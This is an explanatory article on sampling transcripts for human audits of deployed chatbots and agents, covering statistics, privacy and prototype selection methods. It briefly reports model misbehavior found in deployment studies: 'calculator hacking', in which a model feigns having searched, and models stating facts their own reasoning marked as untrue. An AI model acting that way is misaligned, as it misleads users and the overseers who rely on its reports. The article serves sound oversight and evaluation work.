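# Choosing a Small Set of Representative Transcripts for Human Audit of AI Behavior

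## What makes a set of transcripts representative?

In a transcript audit, people check a deployed AI system by reading records of what it did. A transcript is the full record of one conversation or one agent run, including any tool calls. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, running commands or searching the web as it goes. Popular systems produce far more transcripts than anyone could read. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media. A review team might read a few hundred transcripts. What the team learns depends heavily on which ones it reads, and people can mean quite different things when they call such a set "representative".

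A judge model, a language model that labels or scores transcripts, can go through a million of them. People still read transcripts because judge models make mistakes, and those mistakes matter most when the behavior is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes how the company measures signs of mental distress among users, compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test for that disease catches 99% of the sick and clears 99% of the healthy. Among a million people, it flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are not. Only about one flag in a hundred is right, and someone has to check the flagged cases to find that out.

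A judge model also tends to label only what its instructions describe. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) run an automated search for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, then write a grader prompt for each kind worth tracking. They warn that the graders, though validated, may be imperfect. Checking a grader usually means comparing its labels with human labels, which also vary. Clinicians who scored ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Agent runs need the same kind of checking, and the UK AI Security Institute and others have published advice on analyzing agent logs.

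### Three aims

Some audits aim to estimate prevalence, the share of transcripts (or responses, or users) that show a given behavior. They need a sample whose proportions match those of the traffic, or one that the team can adjust to match. If 2% of conversations concern medication, about 2% of the sample should too, after any adjustment, even if many of those conversations are nearly identical.

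A team that wants to survey the kinds of behavior needs only one or two examples of each, and a single odd conversation that resembles nothing else may be more useful than all the repeats about ibuprofen. But the team can't use a deliberately varied sample to estimate how common a behavior is, because a behavior that makes up a tenth of the sample may make up a ten-thousandth of the traffic.

When the aim is to find harmful cases, the team wants to fix a fault, suspend an account or warn a user. It measures success by the number of harmful transcripts it finds per hour of reading, and it has no use for typical traffic. A team can mislead readers if it collects transcripts for one aim and reports them under another, for instance by presenting the hit rate of a search for incidents as the rate of incidents in all traffic.

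### The unit

The team first has to decide whether to count responses, conversations, users or agent runs, because the choice can greatly change the prevalence. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in one week, each has 10 conversations, and each conversation contains 10 responses. The chatbot gives 20 harmful responses, two in each of 10 conversations, and those conversations belong to 5 people.

| Unit | Harmful | Total | Prevalence |
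|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| Conversation | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| User | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

The events are identical in every row, yet the highest figure is 25 times the lowest.

Real figures also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These are signs of distress or attachment in users, not faults in the model. OpenAI's suicide figures, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are less directly comparable because the definition changes along with the unit. The user figure covers explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

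The unit also determines how much a reviewer can see. OpenAI observed that in conversations involving self-harm or harm to others, signals of risk can be spread across messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary exchange. A reviewer who sees only one response may find nothing wrong with it. Williams and colleagues' graders labeled only the final response in each conversation, which makes bad responses easy to count but is a poor way to count conversations that gradually went bad. For agents, the whole run is usually the safer unit, because commands that each look routine can be harmful in sequence.

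Different ways of drawing a random sample can give very different results. Suppose a team has two conversations, one with 2 messages and one with 98. If the team picks a conversation at random and then a message within it, the message comes from the long conversation half the time. If the team pools all 100 messages and picks one at random, it comes from the long conversation 98% of the time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) used the first method for a sample that it calls representative. OpenAI later switched to drawing uniformly over messages for Signals, its public dataset on ChatGPT use, and noted that some of the reported shares changed as a result.

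### The sampling frame

The sampling frame is the list of transcripts that reviewers' samples can be drawn from. It nearly always omits some of what the system did. For Signals, OpenAI excludes deleted conversations and all conversations from users who opted out of sharing messages for training, users who report an age under 18, and deactivated or banned accounts. Williams and colleagues lacked enterprise traffic and conversations with file attachments, among other things.

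Some of these gaps are harmless in a study of ordinary use but serious in an audit. Banned accounts are the clearest example. A company presumably bans people for what they did with the system, so a sampling frame without them lacks many of the conversations that would be most useful in a search for misuse. Minors are another serious omission, because a bad reply to them could matter more than usual.

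More reading doesn't repair a gap in the frame. Let *c* be the share of all traffic that the frame covers, *p*<sub>in</sub> the prevalence inside it and *p*<sub>out</sub> the prevalence outside. The true prevalence is then

*p* = *c* · *p*<sub>in</sub> + (1 − *c*) · *p*<sub>out</sub>

Suppose a sampling frame covers 80% of transcripts, and a behavior appears in 0.1% of the transcripts inside the frame and 0.5% of those outside it. The overall prevalence is 0.18%, but a team that read every transcript in the frame would still report 0.1%.

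The sampling frame can also depend on why someone wants to read the transcripts. According to OpenAI's help page about consumer data, authorized staff and service providers may access user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshoot the product, to handle legal matters, or to improve models. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons, so an investigator with a specific suspicion may open a conversation that is off limits to a team sampling for model improvement. Business and API content is excluded from model improvement by default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out rates a reply thumbs up or thumbs down, the entire conversation may be used for training. If an audit drew on that same pool, it would include opted-out users only through conversations they felt strongly enough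 about to rate.

### Human review and privacy

Setting the frame also means deciding whose private conversations strangers will read. In September 2026, Cox reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. The work, known internally as Project Lily, is meant to improve the model, for example by making it less sycophantic, rather than to audit it for harmful behavior, but it exposes users in much the same way. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it concedes that sensitive details can get through.

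Even with the name removed, other details in a transcript can identify the person. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, which sometimes includes past uses and where the person may live. OpenAI acknowledges in the documentation for its filtering model that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses human review for users who opt in, and says it removes account identifiers beforehand.

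The main objection concerns notice and consent more than anonymity. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. Constantin cites a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must inform people before passing on their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. It is Constantin, not a court, who applies this judgment to Project Lily. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI's help page does disclose that people may access content, but whether that counts as informing hundreds of millions of users is debatable.

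Researchers can learn from messages without reading them. The study by Chatterji and colleagues used an automated pipeline to classify about 1.1 million conversations, and according to an article from Harvard, no member of the research team saw what users had written. This approach works well for sorting messages into known topics but less well for an audit, which is done partly because a person might notice something nobody had thought to classify. Privacy is therefore a reason, in addition to the time reviewers need, to have people read only a small number of transcripts and to choose them carefully.

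### Probability samples and deliberate selection

In a probability sample, every transcript in the frame has a known, nonzero chance of being drawn, called its inclusion probability. These chances need not be equal. If a team draws one in 10 of the long conversations and one in 1,000 of the short ones, each long conversation in the sample represents 10 and each short one represents 1,000, and weighting the counts accordingly restores the proportions of the frame. The chances must be known because the weights are calculated from them, and they must be above zero because weighting cannot make up for transcripts that could never have been drawn.

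Deliberate selection means picking transcripts for what they contain, for example because a user complained, a filter flagged them, or a colleague found them alarming. This is often the right way to stress-test a system. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong, and scored it 92% compliant with the desired behavior. Because of how the conversations were chosen, the remaining 8% does not measure how often ChatGPT fails overall, or even in conversations about mental health. OpenAI warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic.

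Williams and colleagues tested both approaches. They took a uniform sample of real conversations, had a new model write the next reply in each, and used the results to predict whether each kind of misbehavior would become more or less common after release. For comparison, they used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had drawn misbehavior from earlier models. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the uniform sample gave the right direction 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%, little better than chance. The uniform sample had a smaller advantage in estimating the actual rates for one model, GPT-5.4, where it did better in 6 of 9 categories. Nine categories is a small number, and forecasting a new model's behavior differs somewhat from auditing a deployed model, but the result is consistent with sampling theory. Williams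 and colleagues still consider the challenging prompts crucial for stress tests and for rare, extreme risks.

### Embeddings

Several ways of choosing transcripts need a measure of how alike two of them are. They usually get it from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Say that one request for a refund becomes (0.9, 0.1), another becomes (0.8, 0.2), and a request for a love poem becomes (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists *u* and *v*:

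cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom divides out the lists' lengths. The two refund requests score 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The first refund request and the poem score 0.22.

These scores let a computer group a million transcripts, find the typical member of a group, or pick out a transcript that has no near neighbors. Transcripts count as "similar" when the embedding model places them close together, and for long conversations this is probably mostly because they share a topic. If the embedding of a 40-message conversation were the average of its messages' embeddings, one dangerous reply would account for only a fortieth of it, and the conversation would be placed near harmless ones on the same topic.

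### The example deployment

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A chatbot has held 1,000,000 conversations. The sampling frame includes all of them, and each conversation is one unit. An automatic system has given each conversation a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to contain harmful behavior. The conversations are grouped into three bands by score. Reviewers can read 300 of the conversations.

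| Risk-score band | Conversations | Harmful | Prevalence | What the harm looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950,000 | 190 | 0.02% | Ordinary |
| Middle | 45,000 | 450 | 1% | Partly recognizable |
| High | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | Overt, and much alike |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,640 | 0.164% | |

The high band might be full of users who pasted in the same widely shared trick for getting forbidden instructions. A harmful conversation in the low band could be a friendly chat about a sick pet with a wrong dose in the middle. The reviewers know how many conversations are in each band, but not how many of them are harmful. The arithmetic also depends on the reviewers recognizing harm whenever they read it, which the clinicians' disagreements make doubtful.

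Suppose the team picks all 300 conversations at random from the high band. It can expect to find about 60 harmful ones, which is an excellent result if the goal is to find harmful conversations. But if the team reported that 20% of the chatbot's conversations were harmful, its estimate would be about 122 times the true figure. The sample would also be a poor survey of the kinds of harmful conversation, because the 60 would mostly repeat one another and the 640 harmful conversations in the other two bands had no chance of being read.

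## What can 300 random transcripts show?

Suppose the team in the example deployment draws its 300 conversations at random from the whole million instead of from the high-risk band. The sample will contain 300 × 0.00164 = 0.49 harmful conversations on average, so the reviewers will most likely read all 300 and find none.

### Reading a blank result

If a share *p* of the conversations is harmful, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − *p*. When the sample is a tiny part of the frame, the draws are practically independent, so the probability that all *n* of them miss is

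P(nothing found) = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For the example deployment this is 0.99836<sup>300</sup>, or 61%. The other outcomes follow from the same binomial arithmetic.

| Harmful conversations found | Chance | Estimated prevalence | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7% | 0.67% | 2.1% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 1% or more | 2.6% or more |

None of the possible estimates is near the true prevalence of 0.164%. Their average over many samples approaches the true value, but a team usually draws only one sample.

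The upper limit is more useful. For a blank sample, the team looks for the prevalence at which a blank result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives

*p*<sub>upper</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If reviewers find no cases in 300 random transcripts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on prevalence is 0.99%. For a sample of *n* transcripts, this limit is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the reviewers do find cases, the team uses a computer to find the prevalence at which they would find that many or fewer 5% of the time. Some software reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side and raises the limit for a sample of 300 with no cases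 to 1.2%, so a team should say which kind it used.

The 95% means that if many teams drew such samples, at least 95% of them would get an upper limit at or above the true prevalence. It isn't the probability that this chatbot's prevalence is below 1%, which would also depend on what the team had reason to believe before sampling.

In the example, the limit is six times the true figure. Finding no harmful conversations in the sample is good evidence that the million contain fewer than 10,000, but it can't distinguish 1,640 from none. The limit also covers only harm that the reviewers recognize. If they recognize three in four harmful conversations, the limit for all harmful conversations rises to 1.3%.

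If none of the 300 transcripts is harmful, the upper limit on prevalence is practically the same whether they were drawn from a million conversations or a billion. Only reading more conversations would lower it. For a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation, the team would have to read about 1,830. Measuring the prevalence takes far more. The standard error, as a fraction of *p*, is about 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of harmful conversations in the sample. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value, the team needs about 100 harmful conversations, which means reading about 61,000.

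### Several transcripts from one user

All of this assumes that each transcript is independent evidence. That fails if the team picks users first and then reads several conversations from each, perhaps to see how people's use develops, because someone who once got the chatbot to explain how to stalk an ex-partner has probably asked about it again.

Let *m* be the number of transcripts per user, and let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between two transcripts from the same user: 0 if they are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they are always both harmful or both harmless. The variance of one user's total consists of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *ρ* times as large as a variance. Compared with independent transcripts, the variance of the estimated prevalence therefore grows by the factor

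1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent transcripts that would give an equally precise estimate.

Suppose the team reads 10 conversations from each of 30 users, and *ρ* is 0.3. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 conversations provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. If the team finds no harmful conversations, the upper limit on the harmful rate is roughly 3/81, or 3.7%, instead of 1%. If *ρ* were 1, the team would in effect have sampled only 30 users. In the example deployment, the sample would then still contain 0.49 harmful conversations on average, but about 95% of samples would contain none, and most of the rest would contain ten from one user.

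Even a small correlation within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. An agent evaluation with 300 runs might consist of 10 tasks run 30 times each. With *ρ* = 0.1, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 3.9, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 77 independent runs.

A sample with no instances of a harm can't be used to estimate *ρ* for that harm. The team can borrow a value from a more common behavior, or assume the worst and count each user as one observation, which for 30 users gives an upper limit of about 10%. Drawing conversations directly from the frame is better because it avoids the problem. The binomial limits then hold for that frame, however strongly harm is concentrated among a few users.

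Results from 300 random transcripts don't automatically hold for next month's traffic, because conversations from the same period resemble one another. Williams and colleagues found that weekly rates of misbehavior often varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from that model to the next, though updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may account for some of this. Their binomial error bars reflect chance in which transcripts were sampled, but not the choice of weeks.

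### The deployment simulation

The same study is a good test of uniform sampling with a very large *n*. In its simulation, a new model answers uniformly sampled user messages. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 from the deployment of GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier models. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking labeled the replies for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

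The simulation's 92% and the challenging prompts' 54% come from only 13 comparisons, of which the simulation got 12 right and the prompts 7. When changes smaller than a factor of 1.5 are included, the simulation's lead is much narrower, at 20 to 16 out of 27. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in the rates themselves, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

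On average, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 (*p* = 0.66), though it did better in 11 of 20 categories. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that it would do better overall. They point out that many rates barely moved, and that the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is a fair explanation, but a team making a forecast doesn't know which rates are about to change. The researchers also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes. Later they found that they had registered one of the old rates as 74 per 100,000 when it was really 268, a mistake that had favored the simulation.

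They also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehavior could be before they risked missing it, using the binomial formula with stricter requirements than the rule of three. They assumed that their automated search would detect any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and allowed for up to 10 new kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one at 5%, each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. That requires 20 expected appearances, and 20 in 700,000 responses is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. With 300 responses, the same requirements would give a threshold of about 6.5%.

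The search found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's real traffic. How reassuring this is depends on the assumption that the search never overlooks anything that occurs 10 times. The evidence for that is thin. The search would have caught the one new misbehavior known from this period, but that misbehavior was fairly common. Known behaviors are easier to track, but OpenAI still doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. It also warns that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million. The chance of missing it is 90% by the formula above.

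### Calculator hacking

The one new misbehavior was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses but observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. If they had assumed the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's 11.0, they would have been off by a factor of only about 3.

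The researchers compared GPT-5.4's real replies with replies it generated in the simulation from its own users' conversations, and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The choice of conversations therefore probably did not cause the largest errors. A random sample can contain the right conversations and still give a wrong forecast if the model behaves differently in the test.

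An audit of real responses avoids that problem, but at this rate a small one would probably miss the behavior. The chance that 300 random responses include at least one case is 1 − (1 − 0.000352)<sup>300</sup>, or about 10%. A 95% chance requires about 8,500 responses. The team also couldn't use a sample with no cases to choose between the predicted rate and the real one, since 300 responses would contain none 99.5% of the time at the predicted rate and 90% of the time at the real rate.

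Other misbehaviors are rare too. The most common of the 20 in GPT-5.4's traffic was stating facts that the model's own reasoning indicated were untrue. Graders found it in 322 of every 100,000 responses, so a random sample of 300 would miss it 38% of the time.

### Extrapolating to rates below 1/*n*

A team could try to get around these limits by measuring how close each conversation came to going wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) develops a way to do this. A model given the same prompt many times may reply harmfully in, say, 1% of attempts, a share the paper calls the prompt's elicitation probability. This probability indicates how close a conversation came to going wrong even when the first reply was harmless.

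The team first measures the elicitation probability *q* of each test prompt and converts it to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *q*), which rises with *q*. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect this relationship to be nearly straight among the highest scores. Finally, the team extends the line to rarer prompts.

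Say that a team tests 1,000 prompts, and that on its fitted line one prompt in 100 has a score above −2 and one in 1,000 a score above −1.5. Each tenfold step in rarity adds 0.5 to the score. Converting back to probabilities gives the forecast:

| Rarity of the prompt | Score *ψ* | Elicitation probability *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
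| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

In this hypothetical example, the worst prompt in the test would nearly always get a harmless reply, but among 100,000 prompts, the team should expect one that gets a harmful reply about 20% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability that any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the target output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. In most tests the target was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability a computer can calculate directly. They didn't test extrapolation across more than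 three orders of magnitude, or cases where the model gets different kinds of prompts in deployment than in testing.

The method did worse in a later test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246. These factors overstate the usual error because they come from the worst deployment size for each model. With other scores and larger samples, the forecasts were mostly too high. For a score very similar to the offensive-word one, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and slightly too high with 5,000, so a team couldn't fix the problem by always adding the same safety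 margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue convincingly that forecasts can be much too low because the small sample may not contain the most dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimized to extract a password. By the formula for a blank result, a sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including no such attack, while a sample of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the sample includes none, the line describes only ordinary prompts. The same thing can happen with a random 300 from the example deployment, since 61% of such samples contain no harmful conversation.

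A good statistical fit doesn't rule out such errors. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured how quickly the most toxic replies of a small model thin out toward the extreme, with and without noise added to the model's input. With 2,000 prompts, the samples passed a standard test of fit, and the noise seemed to change this measure by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest difference Zhou had decided to count. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou used the top 5% of scores, which came to 100 replies out of 2,000 and would be 15 out of 300.

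In practice, a transcript also contains only one reply to each prompt, which can reveal very little about the elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% got at least one harmful reply when 10,000 random replies were drawn for each request. A team with only 300 logged conversations and the reviewers' verdicts has no scores to extrapolate from.

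A team that can run the model can also use importance sampling, which means making harmful replies more likely and then correcting the estimate for that change. Angell and colleagues did this by altering the model's internal activity, and matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They are also more optimistic about extrapolation, and report that good estimates for individual prompts can predict the risk on untested prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares importance sampling with extrapolation from the model's internal scores in small models. Importance sampling did better, and both beat plain sampling.

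Such shortcuts can fail when the altered model misbehaves differently from the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method that blends the original model with a second one that misbehaves more often. In a hypothetical example from one objection to the method, the second model's favorite insult is "numbskull", while the original's rare insult is "buffoon". Blending in more of the second model makes "numbskull" more common but doesn't help measure how often the original says "buffoon".

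Even an accurate estimate may not measure what an audit needs to know. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behavior, such as extremely long replies, with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the probabilities as prevalence in deployment. For an audit team, results like these are better used to decide where to look further than to estimate how often harm occurs.

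### Where random sampling works well

300 random transcripts are enough to estimate how often common behavior occurs, with enough precision for most decisions. If the reviewers judge that the chatbot flatters the user in 60 of 300 conversations, the estimate is 20%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. Any one kind of behavior that occurs in at least 1% of conversations has at least a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for. The team can also use the same 300 conversations to answer a new question months later, because it didn't choose them with any particular question in mind.

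The team needs only the list of conversations and a random number generator to draw the sample. The selection doesn't use embeddings or risk scores, so flaws in them can't distort it. The team can also state the likely error before anyone starts reading. In the example, finding no harmful conversations among the 300 would leave an upper limit of 1%, or about 10,000 harmful conversations in the million, and the team can decide beforehand whether that answer is worth the reviewers' time.

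## How does prototype selection work, and what does it drop?

A random sample can include many similar transcripts. If a tenth of the conversations are about recipes, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them, and the reviewers may learn little from the last 25. Prototype selection aims to avoid this repetition by choosing real transcripts, called prototypes, that each represent many similar ones. The goal is to find 300 prototypes that together resemble as much of the traffic as possible. The calculation usually uses only the similarities between the transcripts' embeddings, so it doesn't consider whether a transcript is harmful.

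### k-medoids

The simplest method, *k*-medoids clustering, dates from the 1980s. It looks for *k* items, called medoids, that make the total distance from every item to its nearest medoid as small as possible. If *S* is the set of medoids and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between items *i* and *j*, the quantity to minimize is

cost(*S*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*∈*S*</sub> *d*(*i*, *j*)

Medoids have to be real items. That suits an audit, since nobody can read the average of 10,000 conversations.

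Suppose five conversations lie along a line. Two refund requests are at positions 0 and 1, a refund request in verse is at 5, and two love poems are at 9 and 10. The team wants two medoids. *ProtoBandit* (Roy Chaudhuri, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2022) describes the standard algorithm, which has two stages.

The first stage, BUILD, starts with the item that has the smallest total distance to all the others. That is the request in verse, with a total of 5 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 5 = 18. BUILD then adds whichever item lowers the total most. Here any of the other four would lower it to 10, so suppose it picks the refund request at 1. The second stage, SWAP, tries exchanging a medoid for an item outside the set. Replacing the request in verse with the love poem at 9 lowers the total to 6, and no other exchange improves on that. The final medoids are an ordinary refund request and an ordinary love poem, so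 the set no longer includes the request in verse, the only conversation that was a bit of both.

### Facility location

Facility location is nearly the same problem with similarities in place of distances. The name comes from problems such as placing fire stations near the people they serve. The aim is to choose the set *S* of *k* transcripts that maximizes

*F*(*S*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max<sub>*j*∈*S*</sub> *s*<sub>*ij*</sub>

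where *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the similarity between transcripts *i* and *j*, and can't be negative. Each transcript contributes its similarity to its closest prototype, and the other prototypes make no difference to it.

Finding the best set is computationally intractable for large collections, so people use a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the transcript that raises *F* most. In the example with five conversations, let the similarity be 10 minus the distance, so that *F* is 50 minus the total distance. The greedy algorithm first adds the request in verse (*F* = 32) and then the refund request at 1 (*F* = 40). BUILD makes the same choices, and Roy Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the two match in general. The best possible pair scores 44, but the greedy algorithm reaches only 40 because it never removes a transcript it has added.

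It can't do much worse than that, because *F* has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a transcript to a large set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside the large one. Mathematicians call such functions submodular. Adding all *k* members of the best set to the current set would close the gap between their scores, so at least one member must close at least 1/*k* of the gap on its own. The greedy algorithm picks the best single addition, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/*e*, or 37% (*e* is 2.718…). The greedy set therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the best possible score. According to *Leveraging Sparsity for Efficient Submodular Data Summarization* (2017), guaranteeing any higher fraction is also intractable.

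The guarantee covers the similarity score, so a set that meets it can still be far from the best by total distance. The greedy pair in the example reaches 91% of the best similarity score, but its total distance is 10, which is 67% above the best possible 6. If similarity were 100 minus the distance, the same pair would reach 99%. A survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also warns that the guarantee applies to the function, not to how well the subset serves a later purpose. That matters a great deal for rare harm. If similarities run from 0 to 1, a group of 1,000 conversations contributes at most 1,000 to a score that could approach 1,000,000. A set could omit the whole group and still come within a fraction of a percent of the best score.

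Embeddings cause a further difficulty because most texts are at least slightly similar, so one central text partly matches almost everything and later choices add very little. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which used facility location to shorten language-model benchmarks, found that the first few choices captured nearly all of the attainable score. To correct this, the paper kept only the *αn*/*k* largest similarities for each text and set the rest to zero. For a million conversations, 300 prototypes and *α* = 1, each conversation would keep about 3,330. This should also help small, distinctive groups, because a conversation with no prototype among its close neighbors then counts as completely uncovered. But the paper tuned *α* using known benchmark scores, and an audit team has nothing equivalent to tune it on.

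A million conversations also form about 500 billion pairs. Roy Chaudhuri and colleagues make fewer comparisons by considering random candidates and estimating how well each one represents the data. In their experiments, this reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Their theoretical bound is less encouraging for an audit of this size because, in its corrected form, it grows with the cube of the number of prototypes. For 300 prototypes, the cube is 27 million, which is more than the number of conversations. A cruder solution is to draw 20,000 conversations at random and choose prototypes for those. About 20 of the 1,000 overtly harmful conversations in the example deployment's high band would be drawn, so their share of the data would stay about the same.

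### MMD-critic

Facility location might choose just one prototype each for a topic with 100,000 near-identical conversations and a topic with 1,000. MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, is designed to make the mix of prototypes match the mix of the data. It then adds criticisms, which are transcripts from regions that the prototypes represent badly.

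To compare the two mixes, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* as a way of telling whether two samples come from the same distribution. Imagine a function that gives every conversation a number, such as how much it concerns cooking. The function's average over all the traffic may differ from its average over the prototypes. The MMD is the largest such difference over a broad class of functions that can't vary too sharply:

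MMD = max<sub>*f*</sub> | average of *f* over the traffic − average of *f* over the prototypes |

Nobody has to search through the functions. If the similarity measure *s* is a kernel, meaning that it behaves like a product of two vectors, the squared MMD works out to

MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *s*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>) − (2/*nk*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*∈*S*</sub> *s*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>) + (1/*k*²) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*∈*S*</sub> *s*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

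The first term is the average similarity within the traffic, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second rewards prototypes that resemble the traffic, and the third penalizes prototypes that resemble one another. MMD-critic scores a set of prototypes as twice their average similarity to the traffic minus the average similarity among them, and it builds the set greedily, each time adding the transcript that raises this score the most.

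For the five conversations, let *s* be 1 minus a tenth of the distance. The request in verse has the highest average similarity to all five, 0.64, and scores 2 × 0.64 − 1 = 0.28, so the algorithm picks it first. Adding the refund request at 1, whose average similarity is 0.56, raises the score to 2 × 0.60 − 0.80 = 0.40. Adding the love poem at 9 instead gives the same score. As before, the best pair is the conversations at 1 and 9, which score 0.52, but the algorithm has no SWAP stage, so it keeps the request in verse.

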